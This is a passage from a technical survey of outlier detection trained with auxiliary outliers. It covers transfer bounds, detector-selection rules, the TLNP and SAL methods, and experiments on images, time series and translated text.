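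Their paper also allows ordinary data to change between training and use. If P is N(0, 1) in training but N(0.5, 1) in use, the threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 12.6% instead of 5%. A second modulus accounts for this change by giving the largest false-alarm rate in use among detectors that meet a given limit in training.

### Excess error and absolute error

The bounds with ρ and Δ limit excess error, whereas the coverage bounds limit R_T(h) itself. The two are related by

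R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + excess error.

If the best permitted detector is poor, a learner can have no excess error and still miss most outliers. Suppose A and T are both N(0.5, 1) and P is N(0, 1). Training on A then finds the best detector for T, with Δ = 0 and ρ = 1. At α = 0.05, however, that detector misses 87% of the outliers because their distribution overlaps heavily with that of ordinary data.

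With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the running example produces each combination of excess and absolute error. The last column gives the worst result among detectors that are best for A.

| Class and test outliers | Lowest permitted R_T | Δ | Worst R_T after training on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, far | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds, opposite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intervals, far | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals, opposite | 0 | 1 | 1 |

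The definition of Δ and the upper bound apply to thresholds and intervals, but Theorem 4.4 formally doesn't, since these classes have VC dimensions 1 and 2.

When the test outliers are far and the detectors are thresholds, every detector that is best for A flags all of T, so Δ is zero. The exponent causes no difficulty either, because only a threshold above 8 misses any far outlier, and such a threshold misses all of A.

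With intervals and opposite outliers, the worst of the detectors tied for best on A, such as [−5, 3], miss every test outlier, so Δ = 1. This failure cannot be detected from the exponent alone. The exponent is defined by comparing other detectors with the worst of the tied ones, and no detector can miss more of T than [−5, 3] does, so ρ = 1 satisfies the definition.

With threshold detectors and opposite outliers, the false-alarm limit requires t ≥ 1.9, and every such threshold accepts all of T. All permitted detectors therefore have the same error on T, so their excess error is zero.

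The distinction also explains how these results fit with the theorems that require similar distributions. Scott points out that his analysis compares a classifier with the best possible one, while some earlier work requires a small absolute error. The Gaussian outliers at 2 and 5 can be far apart and still have the same best detector, but this doesn't guarantee that the detector catches them, which depends on how far T is from P.

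A richer class does not necessarily reduce the absolute error. Replacing thresholds with intervals lowers the best permitted error on opposite outliers from 1 to 0 but also raises Δ from 0 to 1.

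## Guarantees with a few real outliers or unlabelled deployment data

A learner can't determine the mismatch Δ or the exponent ρ from training data drawn from P and A, so it can't tell how much to rely on its auxiliary outliers. Even a small labelled sample from T helps, because the learner can use it to test a detector trained on A. If no labelled real outliers are available, unlabelled inputs from deployment may serve instead.

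### Choosing between two detectors

Kalan and Kpotufe give a selection rule for a learner with m auxiliary outliers and m_T real test outliers. Under the same false-alarm limit, the learner trains one detector, ĥ_A, to miss as few auxiliary outliers as possible and another, ĥ_T, to miss as few real ones as possible. It then compares them on the real outliers and keeps ĥ_A if

R̂_T(ĥ_A) − R̂_T(ĥ_T) ≤ c · √( (d/m_T)·ln(m_T/d) + ln(1/δ)/m_T ).

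Otherwise it uses ĥ_T. Here d is the VC dimension, assumed smaller than m_T, and c is a constant. The rule needs a tolerance because ĥ_T was trained on the same outliers used in the comparison, which biases the comparison in its favour.

In the running example with intervals and opposite outliers, training on A may return [−5, 3], which misses every test outlier. With δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the tolerance is 0.79 for ten real outliers and 0.33 for a hundred. Since ĥ_T misses none of the real outliers, ten are enough for the rule to reject [−5, 3]. The interval [−3, 3] misses about half, so the rule keeps it after ten but rejects it after a hundred.

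Theorem 4.6 of Kalan and Kpotufe shows that, with high probability and ignoring logarithms, the chosen detector satisfies

excess error on T ≤ min{ Δ + C·(d/m)^(1/(2ρ)), C·(d/m_T)^(1/2) }.

The learner therefore gets roughly the better of the auxiliary-only and target-only rates without knowing ρ or Δ. This rate matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The proof considers two cases. If ĥ_A's true miss rate on T is no higher than ĥ_T's, the gap on the sample stays within the tolerance and the rule keeps ĥ_A. If ĥ_A's true miss rate is higher, any switch to ĥ_T lowers it. The rule's choice is therefore never worse than ĥ_A. The tolerance also limits how much worse that choice can be than ĥ_T, which gives the second part of the bound.

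Setting the two rates equal gives the number of real outliers that would match a given number of auxiliary outliers. With d = 10, ρ = 2, Δ = 0 and 100,000 auxiliary outliers, the auxiliary rate is (10/100,000)^(1/4) = 0.1. The target-only rate reaches 0.1 with 1,000 real outliers, because (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents, again ignoring constants.

| ρ | Rate from 100,000 auxiliary outliers | Real outliers that give the same rate |
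|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 100 |

A mismatch makes auxiliary outliers even less useful. With Δ = 0.05 and ρ = 2, the same 100,000 auxiliary outliers are as useful as about 440 real ones, and even an unlimited number are only as useful as 4,000 real ones.

The theorem's guarantee on false alarms is much looser. It allows a rate of up to α + ε₀, where ε₀ depends on the number of ordinary points, n. For d = 10, a 5% chance of failure and a million ordinary points, ε₀ is about 0.135, so setting α to 5% guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most 18.5%. The exponent must also hold for every detector whose false alarm rate is within α + ε₀.

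### Combining the two samples

The selection rule discards one of the two detectors, even if each sample contains useful information. In *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, Kalan and colleagues use the real outliers as a constraint instead. Their procedure chooses the detector with the lowest loss on auxiliary outliers among those that

- have a loss on the real outliers within 2K/√m_T of the lowest achievable;
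- meet the false-alarm limit on the ordinary sample, with a small allowance.

K is a constant that depends on the richness of the class, the loss function and δ. Auxiliary outliers can therefore affect the choice only between detectors whose performance on the real outliers does not clearly differ.

Their Theorem 1 gives, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

excess loss on T ≤ min{ C·(K/√m)^(1/ρ) + 4Δ, 4K/√m_T }.

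The second part does not depend on A, so it holds even when A is unrelated to T. This protects against negative transfer, the harm that unrelated training data can do. If the loss and the hypothesis class are both convex, Theorem 2 replaces the paper's slightly larger version of Δ with the usual one but adds a term that shrinks as 1/√n.

The protection requires more real outliers than the method's intended users are likely to have. At δ = 0.05, K is at least 5.43 times the largest possible loss, however simple the class, so the second part of the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless there are more than about 470 real outliers. With 4,000 ordinary points, the theorem's limit on the false-alarm rate is at least 8.6 percentage points above α. The bound therefore explains why the procedure should be safe, but it does not guarantee the performance of the detectors that Kalan and colleagues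 trained with 50 real outliers.

The practical version, TLNP, works in three steps:

1. It trains about a dozen networks, each with a different weight on the auxiliary outliers, from zero to 100 times the weight on the real ones. For each network it adjusts the weight on ordinary data until the false-alarm rate is close to α.
2. It keeps the networks whose missed-outlier rate on the real outliers is within 0.5/√m_T of the lowest. With 50 real outliers, a network can miss up to three more than the best one.
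3. From these, it picks the network that misses the fewest auxiliary outliers.

Three of the experiments involve detecting heavy rain. Two of these use ClimSim, a climate dataset with 124 features, and take auxiliary outliers from neighbouring locations. The third is the six-feature experiment with locations in the United States and Africa. In a financial experiment, the task is to predict which borrowers aged 36 or under will fall seriously behind on payments, and the auxiliary outliers are older borrowers who did. In the synthetic experiment, A and T are the same 15-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

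Every experiment in the table used 2,500 auxiliary outliers, 50 real ones and about 4,000 ordinary training points. The false-alarm limit was 10% for the financial data and 5% for the rest. The figures are missed-outlier rates on test data, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | ClimSim, location 26 | ClimSim, location 38 | US and Africa | Financial | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary outliers only | 40% | 22% | 70% | 83% | 42% |
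| Real outliers only | 29% | 26% | 40% | 83% | 60% |
| Both pooled | 39% | 22% | 72% | 84% | 42% |
| Better of the two detectors | 30% | 23% | 40% | 82% | 60% |
| TLNP | 26% | 18% | 37% | 57% | 45% |

The protection worked on the rainfall data from distant continents, where pooling the two samples raised the missed-outlier rate from 40% to 72% but TLNP's rate was 37%. On the synthetic data, where the auxiliary outliers were perfect, the same protection raised TLNP's missed-outlier rate by about three percentage points. If the outliers' mean is 0.5 in each of the 15 features, every detector must miss at least 39% of outliers at this limit, so the auxiliary-only result of 42% was close to the best possible.

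The method in the row "better of the two detectors" adapts Kalan and Kpotufe's rule. It picks whichever detector does better on the real outliers, apparently without the tolerance. On the synthetic data it did as badly as the detector trained on real outliers alone, probably because that detector had overfitted the 50 outliers used for the comparison.

TLNP's result on the financial data is harder to explain. Flagging 10% of people at random misses 90% of defaulters, and using either sample alone did little better, but TLNP missed only 57%. Theorem 1 doesn't explain why combining the samples helped so much, because its bound is only the smaller of two rates. Choosing among a dozen trained networks may account for part of the gain.

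In the ClimSim experiments with 50 real outliers, Kalan and colleagues found that TLNP soon stopped improving as they added auxiliary outliers. They suggest a large Δ as one explanation.

### When the ordinary data change as well

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan and colleagues, November 2025) allows the ordinary data to change from P in training to P′ in use. The learner has samples from P, A, P′ and T. The false-alarm limit now applies to P′, but a small sample from P′ can only roughly check whether the limit is met.

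The procedure first keeps the detectors that do well enough on the samples from P′ and T. It then finds the lowest false-alarm rate among these on the old ordinary data, α̂, and discards detectors whose rate clearly exceeds α̂ (or α, if α̂ is below α). Finally, it chooses a detector close to the best on both A and T. If there is none, it takes the one that does best on T.

The guarantee has two parts. The excess loss on outliers is at most a constant times

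min{ ε_T, Δ′ + φ₁(4ε_A) },

where ε_T and ε_A are the sampling errors for the two sets of outliers, and φ₁ is the transfer modulus, which converts excess loss on A into excess loss on T. The mismatch Δ′ is like Δ, except that the reference detector must meet the false-alarm limit on both P and P′. The false-alarm rate on P′ is at most

min{ α + 2ε_P′, φ₀(α̂ + 2ε_P) },

where φ₀(u) is the largest false-alarm rate on P′ among detectors whose rate on P is at most u. If P and P′ are the same, the result reduces to the earlier bounds.

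Whether the old ordinary data help depends on the direction of the shift from P to P′. Suppose the detectors are thresholds, P is N(0, 1) and α is 5%. If P′ is N(−0.5, 1), the threshold that flags 5% of P′ is 1.145, which flags 12.6% of P. With plenty of data from P, the φ₀ term falls to 5%, so the old data can be used to enforce the limit. If P′ is N(0.5, 1), the threshold that flags 5% of P′ is 2.145, which flags only 1.6% of P. The procedure never sets α̂ below α, so the φ₀ term stays at 12.6% and only more data from P′ can improve the guarantee.

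The theorem requires a convex loss and a convex class, at least as many points from P′ as from T, and some detector with a loss on P′ of at most α/8. It also requires ε_P′ to be at most 7α/16. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, meeting this last condition requires at least 15,000 points from P′.

Kalan and colleagues also show that the procedure can run in polynomial time when the optimisation problem is convex, as it is for linear classifiers with logistic loss. Their experiments fall outside both guarantees because they use neural networks and only 40 ordinary and 40 heavy-rain records from the target location. They used between 50 and 950 source records of each kind. With an informative source, the procedure kept false alarms near the 10% limit, while training on target data alone exceeded the limit by more and missed more heavy rain. With an uninformative source, the procedure did about as well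 as training on target data alone, while training on source data alone missed far more heavy rain.

### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

A deployed system receives ordinary inputs and outliers without labels. If a share π of the inputs are outliers and the ordinary inputs still follow P, the learner can treat the whole mixture as a heavily contaminated auxiliary set with Δ = 0 and ρ = 1. However, with π = 0.1, the learner needs about 100 times as many unlabelled inputs as it would need clean test outliers.

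The mixture can also serve a learner that maximises AUROC instead of fixing a false-alarm limit. The AUROC for separating P from the mixture is

(1 − π)/2 + π · (AUROC for separating P from T),

so the score that is best for one is best for the other. With π = 0.1, however, a perfect detector scores only 0.55 against the mixture and an uninformative one scores 0.50, which makes good detectors hard to tell apart in a small sample.

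If training uses auxiliary outliers instead of the mixture, a shift in the outlier class can change which score is best. The best score stays the same if t/p increases with a/p, as in Neyman-Pearson classification. A density ratio bound also holds for AUROC, because 1 − AUROC is the missed-outlier rate averaged over all false-alarm limits. If the density of T is everywhere at most w times that of A, then 1 − AUROC on T is at most w times 1 − AUROC on A. With w = 5, an AUROC of 0.98 on A guarantees at least 0.90 on T.

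### Filtering the mixture with SAL

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, remove most of the ordinary inputs before training the detector. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), has two stages. The filtering stage works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ordinary data and record the average gradient of its loss. The gradient describes how the loss would respond to small changes in the network's weights.
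2. For each unlabelled input, calculate the gradient as if the classifier's predicted label were correct, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction along which these differences are largest overall, known as the top singular vector. An input's score is its squared length along that direction.
4. Treat inputs with scores above a cut-off b as candidate outliers. The cut-off can be set so that, for example, 95% of the labelled ordinary data fall below it.

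The second stage trains a detector to separate the labelled ordinary data from the candidates.

Theorem 1 bounds both kinds of filtering error. Let L* be the lowest classification loss the network can achieve on ordinary data, and let β limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights. Ordinary inputs in the mixture have an average score of at most 8βL*, plus sampling error. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of them that score above the cut-off b is at most 8βL*/b, again plus sampling error. If the average is 0.01 and the cut-off is 0.2, the filter wrongly picks at most 5% of ordinary inputs.

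For the outliers, the theorem assumes that the average gradients of P and the mixture differ by at least ζ for every classifier with a low enough loss. The average score over the mixture is then at least about ζ². When L* is close to zero, ordinary inputs contribute almost nothing to this average, so the outliers must average about ζ²/π. Du and colleagues measured ζ = 1.09 at π = 0.1 with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, which gives an average outlier score of about 12.

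They conclude that, apart from sampling error, the filter leaves no outliers behind if ζ is at least 1.011√π plus a term that vanishes with L*. At π = 0.1 the first part is 0.32, so the measured gap passes easily. But the published proof appears to omit a division. It rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 by dividing them by their largest possible value, M, yet it uses a lower limit on the average of the original scores. An average of 12 could mean that half the outliers score 24 and the other half score 0, in which case the filter leaves half of them behind. With the division restored, the share left behind is at most

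(M − G)/(M − b),

plus sampling error, where G is the lower limit on the average outlier score. For M = 24, G = 12 and b = 1, this is 52%.

In the experiment with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and photographs of textures as outliers, the filter missed 30% of the outliers at π = 0.1 and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ordinary images. Because ordinary images were nine times as common as outliers, they made up about a third of the candidate outliers.

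The classifier can cause such misses. If it assigns an outlier to some class with near-certainty, the loss for the predicted label and its gradient are both almost zero, so the outlier looks like a well-classified ordinary image.

Theorem 3 bounds the final detector's combined loss on P and T by the lowest achievable loss plus terms for outliers the filter leaves behind, ordinary inputs among the candidates, and sampling error. This bound has the same problem as the filtering bound. The partial-coverage argument avoids that problem by assuming the detector misses every outlier the filter leaves behind. If the filter leaves 30% behind, a detector that catches every outlier of the kind the filter finds could still miss 30% of T. SAL's FPR95 on textures was only 5.73%, so the detector must have flagged most of the outliers that the filter would have left behind.

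Both theorems also assume bounded weights and smooth losses, and they require the number of samples to be at least proportional to the number of weights in the classifier. A network with a million weights would need roughly a million labelled images or more, depending on the constants, whereas the CIFAR experiments used 25,000.

In their main experiments, Du and colleagues trained on ordinary images mixed with 10% outliers from one test set, then tested on other images from the same set. They repeated this for five test sets. WOODS, an earlier method, trains on the mixture under constraints, without filtering it.

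| Method | Average FPR95, CIFAR-10 | Average FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure on the unfiltered mixture | 7.38% | 18.89% |
| WOODS | 3.77% | 7.80% |
| SAL | 0.71% | 1.88% |

The second stage matters a great deal. When Du and colleagues used the filtering score itself as the detector, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 33.58%.

### When later outliers differ from the new sample

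All these guarantees assume that future outliers come from the same distribution as the new sample. If they don't, the sample is another auxiliary set. In the running example, even a thousand far outliers would not help a learner choose [0, 2] over [−5, 3], which misses every opposite outlier. The protection against negative transfer doesn't help either, because it compares detectors only on the outliers already collected.

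If only a share q of future outliers is new, the missed-outlier rate rises by at most q, as in the partial-coverage bound. But the sample gives no information about q.

Labelled outliers can differ from T because of how they were collected, even if T never changes. Suppose they come only from cases that an existing detector flagged, and that detector catches 60% of outliers. A new detector could catch every outlier in the sample and still miss the other 40% of T. Collecting unlabelled data avoids this bias, but a filter such as SAL's can reintroduce it.

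Du and colleagues also tested SAL on kinds of outlier absent from the mixture. They used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, took the mixture's outliers from a collection of 300,000 random images, and tested on the same five sets as before.

| Test outliers | FPR95, same kind in the mixture | FPR95, random images in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.02% | 4.94% |
| Places | 2.57% | 14.76% |
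| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.07% | 2.73% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.01% | 3.46% |
| Textures | 0.90% | 11.60% |

SAL's average rose from 0.71% to 7.50%, still below WOODS (9.64%) and outlier exposure (17.92%) in the same test. Part of the rise may come from shorter training (50 passes through the data instead of 100). The random images were also harder in themselves, since SAL missed 10.20% of held-out images from that collection.

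Detection can suffer even when the outliers in the mixture and the test outliers differ only in image processing. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, Du and colleagues put cropped Tiny ImageNet images into the mixture and tested on resized ones. SAL's FPR95 was 43.11%. When they swapped the two versions, it was 19.30%.

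## Experiments that vary the auxiliary outliers

A direct test of the bounds would change only the auxiliary outliers and keep the ordinary data, the test outliers and the training method the same. Few experiments do this. Wan and colleagues used the same outliers but changed their labels, while the diverseMix and DAL experiments changed both the outliers and the training procedure. Several other experiments come closer, but most of them change the size of the auxiliary set along with its content.

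### Early experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that the choice of auxiliary set matters. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The average area under the precision–recall curve was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely changed it. The sets with more classes probably also held more images, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because cutting the 80 Million Tiny Images collection to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

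This agrees with the direction of Yao and colleagues' Theorem 2. But the test outliers included textures and house numbers, which no CIFAR-100 class depicts. For an unrestricted class of detectors, adding CIFAR-100 classes would barely reduce the shift term on these outliers. The gain on those outliers more likely came from how the extra classes constrained the detector.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that it matters how A differs from P. Detectors trained with noisy versions of ordinary images as auxiliary outliers did not generalize to other kinds of outliers. Those images are close to P but differ from it in only one respect. In the text experiments, making the auxiliary text more like the ordinary text improved detection, because the network could otherwise separate the two by superficial cues. The transfer exponent offers a reason for the text result, since it favours outliers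 near the boundary.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) used far smaller auxiliary sets. On an anomaly-detection benchmark built from ImageNet, detectors trained with a few random natural images as outliers beat the leading methods of the time, and a single useful outlier image gave competitive results. A classifier built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, did even better without any training examples. Sampling theory can't explain success with a single outlier, because with m = 1 and δ = 0.05 the sampling term is 1.22 even for a detector chosen in advance.

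In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared the share of anomalies caught, at a fixed false-alarm rate, by detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies. Training with labelled anomalies could raise or lower that share, depending on which anomalies they labelled and which they tested. Both gains and losses also appeared in later experiments on time series and text.

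### Near and far outliers in time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses all 158 datasets in two public archives, UCR (one measurement channel) and UEA (several channels). Each dataset serves in turn as the ordinary data, with the others as outliers. "Near" outliers come from the same kind of signal, such as another set of heart recordings, and "far" outliers come from a different kind. To keep training and test outliers apart, training uses far outliers when the test outliers are near, and near outliers when the test outliers are far.

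The HyperTF method turns each series and its frequency spectrum into points on a sphere and trains the points of each class to cluster together. An optional extra loss pushes auxiliary series away from the ordinary ones. At test time, the detector flags a series whose features lie far from the average of every class, after allowing for how widely the features normally spread. The table gives FPR95 with this distance as the score. MixOE, which blends ordinary inputs with outliers, is another option.

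| Archive and test outliers | Auxiliary outliers used | Without auxiliary data | With auxiliary data | With MixOE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR, near | Far | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
| UCR, far | Near | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| UEA, near | Far | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| UEA, far | Near | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

Auxiliary outliers helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the fourth, far outliers in UEA, where the harm was concentrated in one group of signals. The missed-outlier rate there fell slightly for all five of the signal types that Lunardi and colleagues list separately, including a drop from 5.56% to 4.54% on human activity. It rose from 1.32% to 5.55% on the remaining types, which they report as a single group. An average over test sets can therefore hide both a small general benefit and a large loss on one group.

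Symmetric distances between A and T, such as the Wasserstein distance and the H-divergence, can't explain why training on far outliers improved detection of near ones while training on near outliers made detection of far ones worse. The density ratio and the transfer exponent depend on direction, so either could differ between the two cases. But if only closeness to the boundary mattered, the exponent would favour training on near outliers, which is the reverse of what happened in UEA.

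The pool of far outliers was also much larger and more varied than the pool of near ones, so size, diversity or distance could explain the result. Lunardi and colleagues interpret MixOE's improvement from 4.21% to 3.03% as a sign that diversity helps most when the available outliers provide little coverage. But the result with no auxiliary data was 3.30%, so MixOE mainly undid the harm from adding outliers. The remaining gain may be noise, since a separate test of what appears to be the same method without auxiliary data gave 2.96%.

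Standard outlier exposure did badly on this benchmark. It missed 76.06% of near outliers in UEA, while an ordinary classifier missed 62.54%. Both methods used the largest softmax probability as the score.

### Auxiliary text for summaries and translations

Hofmann and colleagues varied the amount of auxiliary data in their experiments with AP-OOD, which detects outliers in text. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector. AP-OOD learns how much weight to give each vector in a passage, combines the vectors, and measures how far the result lies from the corresponding result for the ordinary data. When auxiliary text is available, training also increases the distances for that text. The language model stays frozen, so the choice of auxiliary text can't change the vectors it produces.

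In the summarisation experiment, the ordinary data were BBC articles from the XSUM dataset and the auxiliary outliers came from C4, a large crawl of web pages. Detection improved as the number of auxiliary passages rose from zero to 10,000. With embeddings of the input text, the average FPR95 fell from 4.67% to 0.11%. Most of the gain was on news from other outlets, with the rate falling from 12.88% to 0.05% on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The detector already caught all the Reddit posts and summaries of casual dialogues without auxiliary data.

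The results for translation were more mixed. The base model translated English into French and was trained on the WMT15 collection. The auxiliary outliers were 100,000 passages from ParaCrawl, another web collection. The table shows six of the eight test sets and the average over all eight.

| Test outliers | FPR95, no auxiliary training | FPR95, with ParaCrawl | AUROC, no auxiliary training | AUROC, with ParaCrawl |
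|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.07% | 11.63% | 78.49% | 97.98% |
| Subtitles | 66.35% | 29.25% | 87.39% | 95.41% |
| News, 2014 | 95.10% | 63.15% | 56.44% | 89.91% |
| Computing | 21.85% | 16.89% | 95.61% | 97.41% |
| Medical | 61.55% | 79.79% | 80.16% | 81.28% |
| Law | 89.19% | 95.91% | 63.23% | 60.30% |
| Average of eight sets | 75.25% | 49.40% | 74.81% | 88.31% |

The same auxiliary set cut the missed-outlier rate by almost 80 percentage points on the Koran but raised it by 18 points on medical text. AUROC on medical text rose slightly, so the detector ranked the typical medical passage better even though it missed more passages at the 95% threshold. A reader who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the auxiliary data had helped on medical text.

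The other methods in the comparison had the same problem. All four detectors trained with ParaCrawl missed about 96% to 97% of legal text, slightly worse than flagging 5% of inputs at random. They missed between 79% and 82% of medical text, whereas the four embedding-based detectors trained without it missed between 61% and 69%. The cause is therefore more likely to be how ParaCrawl relates to the ordinary data and these test sets than AP-OOD itself. Legal text may also resemble the ordinary data, since the WMT15 training collection includes parliamentary proceedings and United Nations documents.

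On medical passages, the detector trained with ParaCrawl has an excess error of at least 18 points, because an AP-OOD detector with the same nominal false-alarm rate can miss as few as 61.55% of them. In the theory of Kalan and Kpotufe, this means a large mismatch Δ, a large exponent ρ or both. If the detector trained with ParaCrawl missed 1% of held-out ParaCrawl text, the density ratio of medical text to ParaCrawl would have to be at least 80 somewhere in the feature space.

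Even the detectors trained without the auxiliary set A benefited from it somewhat, because Hofmann and colleagues chose those detectors' settings by testing on held-out auxiliary text. They also warn that a poorly matched A can put the boundary between ordinary data and outliers in the wrong place.

### Outlier exposure on images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure to one trained normally. The auxiliary set was TIN-597, which contains images from 597 ImageNet classes. The paper found that outlier exposure helped on most sets of new classes but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It suggests that digits are too different from the photographs in the auxiliary set.

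That explanation fits any bound that grows with the distance from A to T, but one test set is weak evidence for it. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite result, that exposure to natural scenes helped a house-number classifier detect emojis. The distance is large in both cases, which makes the Wasserstein bound vacuous whether or not the detector does well.

Training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images reduced its accuracy on objects from its own classes whose appearance had changed by more than 10%. The bounds on R_T do not include this loss.

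A smaller experiment in the paper relates detection to the similarity between training and test outliers. The classifier learned two ordinary CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and an "outlier" class whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The other 96 classes served as test outliers. The classifier detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

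### Does a measured distance predict the error?

None of these experiments compares detection error with a measured divergence, Wasserstein distance or density ratio between A and T. The closest is the keyboard-and-porcupine experiment, which uses BERT, a language model, to measure how similar each test class is to the ordinary classes and to the training outliers. Detection was better for test classes that resembled the training outliers.

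However, the measurement compares the names of the classes, not the images. The CIFAR-100 class "mouse" contains animals, for example, but the word may also be close to "keyboard" because of its other meaning. Similarity to cups and skyscrapers is also hard to separate from dissimilarity to porcupines, and outliers that look unlike the ordinary data are easier for any detector to flag. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that T should be closer to A than to P, which the Wasserstein bound also requires, but it doesn't test the numerical bound.

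A proper test could use the translation benchmark, where the features are frozen. For each of the eight test sets, an experimenter could estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell its embeddings from ParaCrawl's. Repeating this with several auxiliary sets of equal size would show whether a larger divergence goes with a larger gap between R_T and R_A. The analysis would also need to account for how hard each test set is to separate from P, since that difficulty alone could produce a correlation.

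The bounds are upper limits, so a weak correlation between distance and error would not refute them. The far outliers in the running example, for instance, have a small error despite their large distance. Finding no correlation would show that the distance is a poor guide for choosing auxiliary data. An experiment would contradict the one-class bound only if it found a detector whose error on T exceeds its error on A by more than the divergence and sampling error allow, which can happen only if the divergence estimate is wrong.

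### Pretrained features

Detection often works on test outliers that the auxiliary set does not seem to cover. One reason may be that a pretrained network already represents those outliers differently from the ordinary data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) gives an example with a small auxiliary set. The ordinary data were photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four of them diseases. All the methods started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images from classes outside the main ImageNet set, chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them.

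The table shows FPR95 on three sets of test outliers. The energy method combines all the network's class scores into one number and trains the network to make that number higher for outliers.

| Training method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no outliers | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Independent score for each class, no outliers | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
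| Energy fine-tuning | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| Extra "outlier" class | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

The last three methods used the same auxiliary images, so the distance between the raw images in A and T was the same for each. Yet their missed-outlier rates on flowers ranged from 84.7% to 0.1%, and outlier exposure missed more flowers than a method that used no outliers. These differences must come from the training method, the features and the shape of the acceptance region rather than the distance between the raw images.

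Shah treats the extra class as a kind of upper limit on performance because it assumes labelled outliers of a known kind. But the labelled outliers came from ImageNet-O, not from the test sets. Training for the extra class also started again from the ImageNet weights, which may have given the method another advantage. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier, which may already have lost features that distinguish cars and flowers. Measuring how much the pretraining contributed would require training a version of each method from random weights.

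Without an auxiliary set, larger pretrained networks also detect outliers better than smaller ones. In *Wrong Questions*, a ResNet-50 scored by its largest logit missed 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the main ImageNet set. A much larger network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, missed 44.8%. The two networks differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the improvement.

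In the feature version of the coverage bound, this explanation can be expressed as a small ratio w_φ, provided that the same features also separate T from P. The paper tests this separation by training a linear classifier directly on labelled features from P and T. Even with features from the largest network, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%, so no auxiliary set would let a linear detector on those features do much better.

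Features that work well for one set of outliers may also work poorly for another. In the paper's experiments, keeping only the directions in feature space that were most useful for detecting ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set, but worsened detection of textures and of animals and plants from iNaturalist. Selecting features by their usefulness on A could likewise worsen detection of T.

### Simple boundaries

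Another explanation is that the detector accepts only a compact region around the ordinary data. Suppose each detector in the running example can accept only an interval centred on 1, the middle of P. If it accepts all of P and flags all auxiliary outliers on [4, 6], its interval extends at most 3 units in each direction, so it also flags the far outliers and the opposite ones, although A covers neither. The localized discrepancy is zero for both.

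Lunardi and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules supports this explanation. They changed only the score, keeping the networks and auxiliary training data the same. On near outliers in UEA, FPR95 was 84.57% for the largest softmax probability, 7.62% for the distance to the nearest training example and 4.94% for the scaled distance to the class averages. The distance scores accept only inputs near the training data, while a softmax classifier may be confident arbitrarily far from it. However, the softmax score is at a disadvantage in this comparison because HyperTF does not train its softmax output to be uncertain on outliers.

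In the summarisation experiment, nearly all the methods reached almost perfect detection on Reddit posts and dialogues with eight auxiliary passages. One of them was a plain classifier trained to separate ordinary text from auxiliary text, which can't work without outliers. For a single detector chosen in advance, the sampling term with eight outliers is 0.43, so no bound based on that term could guarantee almost perfect detection. The features and the bias of training towards simple boundaries must therefore explain much of the performance, but the experiment does not separate their contributions.

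The localized discrepancy and the distribution-shift term of Yao and colleagues can reflect a preference for simple boundaries, but only if H contains just the detectors that training is likely to return. The transfer exponent can too, because it compares errors on A and T only for detectors in H. Nobody has specified such an H for the neural networks in these experiments. The preference can also fail, as when a simple boundary between WMT15 and ParaCrawl apparently left much of the legal and medical text on the ordinary side.

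### Overlap between datasets

Outlier exposure in its original form lets an experimenter use any sufficiently broad auxiliary set, so A and T can overlap, and some test outliers may be more familiar to the network than they appear. Lunardi and colleagues point out that overlap makes a benchmark misleading, because a network can learn to recognise particular datasets instead of outliers in general. Their benchmark therefore uses separate near and far groups.

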